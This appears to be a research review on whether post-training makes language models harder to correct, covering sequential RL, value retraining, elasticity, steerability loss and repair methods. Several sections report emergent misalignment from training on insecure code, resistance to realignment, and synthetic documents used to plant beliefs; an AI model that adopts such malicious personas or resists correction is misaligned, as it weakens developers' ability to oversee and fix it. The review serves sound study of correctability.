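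The harm also varied between the three chat tests. The model trained on mathematics first did worse than the model trained on chat alone by 22 points on AlpacaEval and 9 points on WildBench, which both compare a model's replies with another model's. It scored higher on creative writing, with 43.9 compared with 41.7, although low entropy might seem most damaging there. It had also learned a great deal in the second round, since the model trained only on mathematics had an average chat score of 3.3.

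Order mattered even more with a third round, on instruction following. The model finished with 39.2 on instruction following and 59.9 on mathematics when it had trained on chat before mathematics, but with 26.2 and 0.9 when it had trained on mathematics before chat. The model with the 0.9 score had probably not forgotten mathematics. In earlier trials, Cai and colleagues had seen mathematics scores drop sharply during chat training unless the mathematics reward also required a strict answer format. The collapse in Tiwari and colleagues' search task could have a similar cause.

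### When earlier rounds help

Earlier rounds can also make later tasks easier. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five sequences of four to ten related tasks. The average score after sequential training was 88% of the score from training on all the tasks in a sequence at once. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.5 points, so forgetting accounted for only part of the gap.

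The two text sequences, which used Qwen3-4B, are the most informative, because the other three used multiple-choice questions about images, on which the models started at about the 25% they would get by guessing. In the sequence of ten puzzle tasks, the average score rose from 17.5% to 49.9%, compared with 65.3% for joint training. In the sequence of six algebra tasks, it rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, close to the 90.0% for joint training. Training on earlier tasks raised a task's score by an average of 17 points in the puzzles and 20 in algebra before its own training began.

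Earlier rounds of RL can help a model learn a task it almost never gets right. One such task was a puzzle about measuring an amount of water using jugs of other sizes. The original model gave no correct answer in 16 attempts at each of 64 of these puzzles, so RL on that task alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce. But the model's success rate on them rose during the rounds before it was trained on them. In one example, the original model found the right steps but kept rechecking them until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. Earlier training may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model to finish within the limit. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that later rounds can also improve performance on an earlier task. A model trained first on a calendar task and then on several others scored 0.742 on the calendar task, compared with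 0.540 for a model trained on it alone.

Luo and colleagues also closed most of the gap on the puzzle tasks without changing the network, by replacing 5% of the new problems with old ones and having the current model write fresh answers to them. This raised the final score from 49.9% to 64.5%, and the average gain during each task's own training from 15 to 29 points. The model could evidently still learn much more from each round than it had under ordinary sequential RL. Tiwari and colleagues' replay of old problems brought no such benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues chose problems the model solved about half the time, which give RL the most signal.

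Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier policy was a less reliable remedy. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered the gain during each task's own training by 5 points on average, but its effect ranged from lowering the gain by 25 points to raising it by 17. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise found that, in models that accept images, GRPO's KL penalty reduced learning on new tasks and did not prevent forgetting.

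These improvements did not come with a consistent change in entropy. In both text sequences, scores were higher with replay and final entropy was almost 50% lower. In two of the image sequences, scores were also higher with replay, but final entropy was more than twice as high. Luo and colleagues measured entropy only at the end of training, so we can't tell from their results whether a model with low entropy before a task learns that task more slowly.

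### Answers that disappear during RL

A round of RL can also remove answers that a later round would need. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied this without changing the task. It used successful answers from RL runs for SFT, either in the order the run had produced them or in random order. The answers were the same, so any difference had to come from their order.

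In five of six comparisons, training in the original order gave a lower pass@64 than training in random order. The largest gap was on mathematics, 51.9% compared with 59.4%. Models trained in the original order had lost some solutions that those trained in random order could still find. For one coding model, both versions fitted new answers about equally well, but the one trained in the original order fitted old answers worse, which is a sign of forgetting rather than reduced plasticity.

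Shen and colleagues point out that RL cannot bring back a behaviour the model no longer samples. When they mixed earlier successes back into the ordered SFT, pass@64 rose in all six comparisons, by up to 7.2 points.

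## Can an aligned model be retrained to different values?

The tests in the previous section mostly gave a model a new task. A change of values is closer to a true correction, because the developer wants a different answer to a question the model already answers. A developer may decide that a chatbot should stay neutral on a political question where it used to take a side. Chen and colleagues call updates for changing preferences and safety rules "continual alignment". SFT trains directly on the new answer, so it avoids the vanishing gradient that slows RL. We should therefore expect the difficulty of retraining to depend on the training method and on how clearly the data shows the new value.

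### How fine-tuning sets a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics as fine-tuning progressed. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, drawn from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's stance is the average of these probabilities. In a manual check of 100 answers, the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

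The experiments started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, was mostly neutral (72% of the relevant examples). Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, was mostly supportive (67%). On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The developers of both datasets meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular values.

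Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, and with PPO, an RL method that uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Stances mostly stayed close to where SFT had left them. On abortion, for example, no stance moved by more than 0.13 in the UltraFeedback runs. But SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the overall change as minimal is too strong for some topics.

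### Weak signals or a rigid model?

The datasets are a simpler explanation for these results than the possibility that SFT had fixed the models' values. The preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Preference training reinforces whatever distinguishes the two answers, so the models learned almost nothing from these pairs about which stance to take.

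Bhatia and colleagues tested this by building a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. They labelled the supportive answer as preferred in some runs and the opposing answer as preferred in others. DPO training with the supportive answers preferred raised the smallest Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. With the labels swapped, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO changed it by no more than 0.02 with either labelling.

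The large change with DPO shows that SFT had not made the model's values rigid. PPO's failure is harder to interpret. PPO learns from the model's own answers, and the model rarely opposed immigration, so a lack of examples could explain why PPO did not increase opposition. But that cannot explain why PPO failed to increase support, which the model already expressed often. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

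One proposed explanation for DPO's partial reversal is that the training signal is weaker when the preferred answer is unlikely under the reference model. But for a choice between two answers, DPO's initial gradient on the gap between their logits is the same whatever their probabilities. The gradient then shrinks as the odds move away from those of the reference model. If training multiplies the odds of an answer by 20, its probability rises from 50% to 95%, but from 1% to only 17%. A model can therefore respond equally strongly to training in both directions but complete only one of the changes, because the odds have further to move when it starts out nearly certain of the other answer.

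### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) argues that models resist change, but only in one direction. The paper describes models that tend to return to their pretrained behaviour after alignment as elastic.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. The average compressed length per token is the training loss measured in bits. A model with limited capacity cannot compress every dataset perfectly. Larger datasets contribute more to the total length, so the model minimizes that total by fitting them more closely than smaller ones.

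Adding a small third dataset to the pretraining and alignment data worsens compression of both older datasets, but it does so faster for the alignment data, roughly in proportion to how much smaller that dataset is. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

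The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The order therefore matters in practice, but the formula doesn't account for it.

Ji and colleagues looked for two effects in real models. To test what they call resistance, they saved three checkpoints during SFT of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers, though sometimes by only 0.0002. The loss is a weak measure of how hard a model is to retrain, because it includes the entropy of the target answers, which may differ between checkpoints.

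The second effect, rebound, is more surprising. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable text, which was either positive film reviews or safe replies. They then trained each model on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more desirable examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round of training and ended lower. The scores levelled off after the initial fall, which was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

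Rebound conflicts with the simple hypothesis that certainty slows every change. The models trained on 10,000 desirable examples reversed fastest, even though they were probably the most certain of the desirable behaviour and so should have reversed slowest. Their certainty is inferred from their training, not from measured entropy. Pretraining may have left the old behaviour in the weights, where a little training could bring it back. A behaviour the base model never had could still be hard to teach.

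Pretraining may not fully explain the rebound. If the models were only returning to a shared starting point, their scores should converge, but the models with the most desirable training ended with the lowest scores. Training on thousands of positive film reviews also teaches a model how to write film reviews, which could help it learn to write negative ones. Part of the rebound may therefore be transfer between two similar tasks.

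### Restoring a misaligned model

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Research on it suggests that alignment is not hard to restore once a model has lost it, as it would be if models returned only to their pretrained behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. Far fewer than 6,000 examples might have been enough to cause the problem, so these figures do not show that restoring alignment is easier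 than removing it.

The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on health advice, which was unrelated to the original habit of writing insecure code, mainly removed the broad misalignment. That model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

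Their study of the model's internal activity offers a possible reason for the speed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text and was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The narrow training may therefore have made GPT-4o act like a character it had learned from the pretraining text, without erasing the well-behaved assistant. That assistant came largely from post-training, so a model can return quickly to behaviour learned in post-training as well as in pretraining.

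Wang and colleagues also compared models with and without safety training. After SFT on incorrect advice, both versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. After RL that rewarded incorrect advice, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. This fits the theory of rare answers, because if safety training had made harmful answers rare, RL would have had fewer of them to reinforce, while SFT supplied them directly. The two comparisons used different models, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

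GPT-4o may also be unusually responsive. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared after the models had learned the narrow task, and in most cases developers could have stopped training early enough to avoid it and still kept over 90% of the task performance.

### Repeated reversals

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's training history affects how easily it changes. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases that alternated between risky and safe financial advice, starting with risky advice in some runs and safe advice in others. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to realign the model and make it hard to misalign again, since it stayed aligned through another round of risky advice.

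But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again after it had recovered. Counts of the examples needed to restore a model are therefore hard to compare unless the old and new answers differ only in content.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that retraining models that had been made less safe often restored their safety only partly. They tested six fine-tuning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. DPO generally restored the most safety, but it also harmed general ability the most, especially in Llama. Over repeated rounds, the model became harder to change in either direction, and its general ability declined.

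This is the clearest sign of lost plasticity in these experiments, since a pull towards one preferred behaviour would not make retraining harder in both directions. But general ability also fell, which suggests that training had damaged the networks more widely, so the result is weak evidence on whether low entropy was responsible.

The direction of a reversal can also matter. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) studied assistants that expand on a request more than the user wants. Preference-style training could curb extreme over-expansion more easily than it could restore a stable middle ground in models trained to give minimal answers.

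### Do instruction-tuned models learn more slowly?

An early study, *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (Gupta, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), found that an instruction-tuned model learned new supervised tasks faster than its base model. If fine-tuning made models generally harder to train, the base model should have learned faster. The study compared T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with Tk-Instruct, a version of it already trained to follow instructions on 757 tasks. It tested both on 119 new tasks, scoring how closely their answers overlapped with reference answers.

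T5-3B scored 71.0 after training on all the available data for the new tasks. When Tk-Instruct trained on all the tasks together, it scored 70.4 with 6% of the data and 73.1 with 25%. With a separate model for each task, it scored 68.3 with 6% and 71.7 with 25%. But instruction tuning made models worse at rewriting questions and generating titles.

Tk-Instruct had seen more tasks as well as more instructions, so Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-3B on the same 757 tasks without the instructions. With up to 200 examples of each new task, this version scored 64.3 and Tk-Instruct scored 68.3, so learning to follow instructions helped beyond the extra practice. But Tk-Instruct already scored 54.3 on the new tasks without further training. It needed less data to reach a given score partly because it started closer, so needing less data doesn't by itself show that it gained more from each example.

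More recent comparisons show smaller differences. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, compared base and instruction-tuned models as starting points for further pretraining and fine-tuning, and found similar results with a slight advantage for the instruction-tuned models. In a small-scale test, this advantage appeared only in coding. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and converged faster during RL, but finished only about 2% ahead on average.

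So instruction tuning does not generally slow learning. But in all three studies, the new task built on what the model had learned from instruction tuning. None of the studies trained a model to stop giving an answer that earlier training had made more likely.

### The side effects of retraining

How easily a model can be corrected also depends on how much else changes when a developer retrains it. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about invented companies, people and AI systems to give the models new beliefs and behaviours. They either trained the finished model directly or used grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

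The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four target behaviours. Preference strength measures how consistently a model prefers one item to another across 500 items. Zero means its choices are random.

| | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the invented entities in the documents are real | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Target behaviour score | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
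| Gap in belief between real and unrelated made-up entities | 87.4 points | 31.4 points | 69.7 points |
| Preference strength | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |

Training instilled the new beliefs in the finished model almost as readily as in the base model. Direct training was also better than grafting at changing behaviour, especially in Llama 3.3 70B, where it scored 74.6 and grafting scored 42.5. But it did much more damage to unrelated beliefs. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before either.

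The pattern also held in a single run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Preference strength fell from 67.7 to 56.8 with direct training, but only to 63.4 with grafting. Nutter and colleagues suspect that direct training interferes with what post-training had taught the model. *GIFT* (2026) describes a similar method for ordinary tasks, Shadow-FT, which learns its changes on the base model because training instruction-tuned models directly can be unstable.

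Certainty could contribute to this damage. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts" as a main source of catastrophic forgetting. These are tokens where the model's prediction has low entropy but gives the token in the training example a low probability. SFT pushes hardest on these tokens because its push grows as the training token's probability falls.

To correct a near-certain answer, a developer has to train on confident conflicts, which are tokens where the training data contradicts a confident prediction. Low entropy might therefore leave supervised retraining fast but make it more damaging to the model's other abilities. Training less on these tokens would protect those abilities but also weaken the correction.

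No published study seems to have measured how a model's entropy affects how hard it is to retrain to new values. Such a study would need to compare models with similar abilities but different entropy on the same question, and measure how many examples each model needs and what abilities it loses.

### Adjusting the strength of alignment

Some corrections need more or less of an existing behaviour instead of a new one. For these, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, combine an aligned model with the reference model it came from. At each token, they mix the two sets of logits:

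mixed logits = λ · (aligned logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits).

A λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the aligned model. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values move the model in the opposite direction from alignment.

The formula follows from the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. Dividing the aligned probability by the reference probability recovers that exponential, up to a constant. Raising the exponential to the power λ has the same effect as multiplying the reward by λ. The formula is exact for whole answers but approximate when applied one token at a time.

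In the earlier example, RL raised an answer's probability from 60% to 92%. A λ of 0.5 makes the probability 80%, a λ of 2 makes it 99%, and a λ of −1 makes it 17%.

Running two models for every token takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first trains the reference model to match the mixed distribution, which leaves a single model with a fixed λ. The second trains a copy of the network's bottom layer, runs the text through both the copy and the original, and mixes the resulting logits. This lets a user adjust λ after training, but it doubles the memory needed to store the text's intermediate results.

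They tested the first approach on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote very long solutions. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained from the same model with 3,800 GPU-hours of RL. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepScaleR's solutions were 34% shorter than the original model's. After 200 steps of training at λ = 1.5, the new model's solutions were 37% shorter than the original's, and it solved 41% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 37.5% for DeepScaleR and 30% for the original. At λ = 10, solutions were 51% shorter, but accuracy on the AIME fell back to 30%.

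The second approach worked on conversational models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Strengthening the alignment of Qwen2.5-7B by raising λ from 1 to 2 increased its win rate on AlpacaEval from 26% to 31%. But its score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 6.7 to 5.6 out of 10, probably because the alignment data contained only single-turn conversations.

Mixing can change how strongly a model expresses the values it has already learned, but a developer who wants different values needs an aligned model that has them. Mixing is also less gradual when the aligned model is nearly certain. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 50% and the aligned model gives it 99.9%, a λ of 0.5 only lowers the probability to 97%. To lower it to 90%, the developer has to reduce λ to about 0.32. The developer must also have kept the reference model, because it is the source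 of the variety.

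## Does fine-tuning make a model harder to steer with a prompt?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to correct a model, but it works only if an instruction can override the model's default, meaning what the model does when the prompt leaves the choice open. A strong default can be harmless. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of an assistant that usually suggests recipes with animal products, which does no harm if the assistant switches when a user mentions being vegan. They call the narrowing of a default "default collapse" and the weakening of a prompt's effect "steerability loss", and a model can have either without the other.

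### Examples that contradict a habit

An early test of steerability gave models prompts containing examples with flipped labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "negative", and checked whether they labelled new text the same way. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models were worse at this than models with only pretraining, but better at learning from examples whose labels did not contradict the usual meaning.

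In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found a similar split across many more tasks. They distinguish between examples that elicit a skill the model already has, such as translation, and examples that must override its default predictions, such as one person's answers to an opinion survey. Only the second kind tests what they call in-context steerability. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each instruction-tuned model, they tried three prompt formats and counted the best.

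On steering tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-tuned models train on. On eight ordinary tests of skill and knowledge, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

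The drops in accuracy could be small, though. In one task, the model saw up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had to predict the next one. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before instruction tuning and 40.4% after it. The loss on the person's actual answer rose much more, from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, so the typical probability of that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model picked the right answer almost as often but put far too much probability on its picks. This matters a great deal to someone simulating a range of opinions, but less to a developer who only needs the model's top answer to change.

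Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, but they did not test this explanation.

### When fine-tuning makes steering easier

Preference training can also improve steerability. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested how well fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 write statements from the viewpoint of a described person with a stated opinion. Models trained with SFT expressed the requested opinion 81.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for DPO and 90.3% for RLHF. The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner because those models come from a single family, while the RLHF models had different training data.

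The more steerable models also wrote less varied statements, with variety of meaning falling by up to 58%, so a model with a narrow range of outputs can still follow instructions well. A model's default position on an issue, measured by a multiple-choice survey, was also the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

All the models had more trouble with unusual combinations, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending, and sometimes reverted to the stereotypical opinion. The stereotype seems to have been harder to override than the model's own survey answer.

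The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that when a prompt contradicted facts a model had memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt first rose during instruction tuning and then fell. A little tuning may train a model to rely on its prompt, while further tuning may strengthen learned behaviour that conflicts with it.

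Some resistance is also desirable. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that in three model families, the instruction-tuned versions were less likely than the base models to accept a short false statement in the prompt. The paper interprets this as sensible scepticism, because the models showed it only towards brief, unsupported claims. But a model might be just as sceptical when a developer uses one unsupported line to tell it that a fact has changed since training.

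### Training a model towards one side

Released base and instruction-tuned models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of fine-tuning reduces steerability. Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, which include individualism versus collectivism, acceptance of hierarchy, and tolerance of uncertainty. For example, a question about tolerance of uncertainty might offer a choice between a fixed itinerary and flexible plans for a trip.

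For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which gave 12 copies per model and method. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. To increase the pressure, they trained for longer or weakened the pull towards the original model. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

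They then tested each copy in three ways, always presenting the two options in both orders and averaging the probabilities:

- **Default.** The prompt gives no guidance, and the measure is how often the model prefers the option it was trained towards.
- **Steerability.** The prompt describes one end of the dimension as a principle and tells the model to follow it without exception. A question counts only if the model picks the requested option for both ends.
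- **Recognition.** The prompt describes the same principle but asks only which option fits it better. Again, the model must be right for both ends.

In a free-form version of the default and steerability tests, the model answered in its own words and another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each answer's position from 1 to 7. The table shows average results for the 12 copies of Llama 3.1. The last column refers to a later repair described below.

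| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering (4 = no effect, 7 = full effect) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training examples. By the end of training, the models chose the trained side almost every time, even when the prompt stated that any answer except the requested one would be wrong. The loss carried over fully to new topics, with steerability of about 1% on both work and family questions. Some of the trained models put little probability on either answer letter, which makes their scores less reliable. But steerability was at most 0.9% in all six models that still put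 at least 80% of the probability on the two letters.

The loss of steerability was much smaller in free-form answers. When told to argue for the side opposite to their training, the models scored 5.12 at the end of SFT, still on the requested side of the midpoint. The same models almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test. One-sided SFT used only multiple-choice questions, so it seems to have made the models' choice between two listed options much harder to change than the view they argue for in free-form answers.

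### Does more pressure always reduce steerability?

With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability depended on how strongly training kept the model close to its original distribution. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest constraint (β = 0.5) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 20). A developer can therefore make a model favour one side on nearly every question and still be able to steer it. This comparison does not show whether certainty matters, because a default counts as collapsed whether the preferred option has a probability of 60% or 99.9%. Dierking and colleagues did not report entropy, so the models that stayed steerable may have been less certain.

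RLHF gave mixed results. In the multiple-choice test, steerability fell during training at every setting, and it fell faster when the pull towards the original model was weaker. The free-form test showed the opposite pattern, and the models with weak reward pressure ended up least steerable (4.31 at β = 10, compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000). At β = 10, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and 31% of their free-form answers were malformed, so general damage to the outputs could account for part of the loss of steerability.

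Dierking and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the people who supplied the preferences would protect the minority view. With 25% of the training labels reversed, the model trained under the strongest reward pressure favoured the majority side by default on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). The reward model had learned to score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and RL then amplified that gap exponentially. With 45% of the labels reversed, the trained model still favoured the majority side on 70% of questions.

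### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to follow a requested view because it cannot tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but gives another answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition test to separate them. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answers. On a smaller set, it recognised them but did not give them.

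The name "can't" may be too strong. A model that guessed independently each time would be right about both principles on a quarter of the questions. The trained Llama models were right about both on 11%, so they must often have chosen the same option whichever principle the prompt described. We would expect this if they habitually picked the trained side whenever two options appeared. The free-form answers also suggest that the models still knew what the other side would say.

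Results from a second dataset weaken the evidence that steering depends closely on recognition. The dataset uses Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any one-sided training, Llama 3.1 recognised both groups' positions on only 13% of the questions but was steerable on 46%. One-sided SFT raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%, whereas the two had moved together on the cultural questions.

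### Severe in the prompt, cheap to repair

To test the link between recognition and steerability directly, Dierking and colleagues took the 12 Llama models whose steerability had collapsed and trained them on recognition questions. These questions used the same scenarios as before, but with the correct answer for each principle. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%. In ten of the 12 models, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. In the other two, it did so for 74% and 35%.

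This repair also worked in free-form answers, making steering slightly more effective than in the original model, but about 13% of the answers were malformed, and one of the 12 models gave a usable answer only 21% of the time. On the political survey questions, the repair raised steerability from 31% to 66%, above the original 46%.

Dierking and colleagues caution that this does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one could transfer directly to the other. They also ran each configuration only once. For correctability, though, the cause matters less than what can change the models' choices. No instruction they tried did so reliably, but a short round of supervised training did. The ability to give the other answer was evidently still in the weights and easy to recover.

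The result fits the earlier calculation in which SFT quickly reverses even a near-certain preference. It also means that the difficulty of a correction depends on who is making it, since a developer can restore steerability with a few hundred labelled questions but a user who can only write prompts has no way to do so.

Symbol tuning, which teaches a model to treat the labels in its prompt as arbitrary symbols, has had similar success. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning had removed the models' ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, even though its training data contained no flipped labels. On some datasets, accuracy rose from no better than chance to well above it.

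Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to restore steerability more broadly. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's opinions or a series of random draws. The model trains for a single pass and only on the outputs. Because the outputs vary, the model does best by spreading its probability over the plausible ones and updating as it sees more examples.

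Spectrum Tuning reduced the base models' loss on held-out multiple-choice steering tasks in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy changed less, improving in three comparisons and worsening in two. On tasks with many valid answers, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model produced about 40 distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts when given only a description, while the instruction-tuned version produced 6.

The same method largely repaired models that were already instruction-tuned. The table shows the average loss on the held-out multiple-choice tasks, relative to the standard version of Spectrum Tuning.

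| Model | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 |

Much of the gain may come from the training format. With a tenth of the usual data, training on ordinary questions with one right answer reduced this loss as much as training on varied data did (both to 1.03), as long as the sequences had the same layout. The varied data was more useful for matching the spread of human opinions. The standard Spectrum Tuning models generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on ordinary benchmarks, which is a drawback for developers who want an assistant.

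### Controlling the default during training

Recognition training leaves the collapsed default mostly in place. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the collapse, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q for how often each view should appear, and training subtracts a second penalty from the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − KL(π‖π₀)/β − KL(p‖q)/η,

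where p is how often the model actually expresses each view and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. In the optimum, the frequency of each view is proportional to

(its frequency under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (its target frequency)^α, with α = β/(β + η).

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give two views 99.9% and 0.1%, and the target is an even split. If η equals β, the optimal split is about 97% to 3%. With the experiments' settings, β = 100 and η = 1, the split is about 52% to 48%. The penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, training still favors the better-rewarded answers.

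In practice, a language model judges which view each answer expresses, and training matches the target across all relevant prompts taken together. The trained model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest.

Dierking and colleagues have tried the method in only two preliminary runs, each of which rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target for another dimension. In one run, the rewarded side's share of the default rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether such methods preserve steerability in practice.

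### Steering from inside the network

A developer with access to the weights can also steer a model without a prompt, by changing its internal activations as it runs. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trains a small add-on that adjusts how some layers transform their inputs. Setting the add-on's control to +1 or −1 should push the model towards or away from honesty. The add-on is trained on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest, and is tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas.

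Clark applied the method to successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which belongs to the model family in which Karouzos and colleagues had traced the loss of variety. The score rises when an answer changes as intended, and falls when it changes in the wrong direction or when answers to unrelated questions change.

| Stage | Instruct route | Think route |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
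| RL (final model) | 0.3 | 6.4 |

DPO lowered the score on both routes. RL for reasoning then raised it, while RL for chat and safety did not. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters that block persona changes, whereas reasoning training keeps the model's internal structure flexible.

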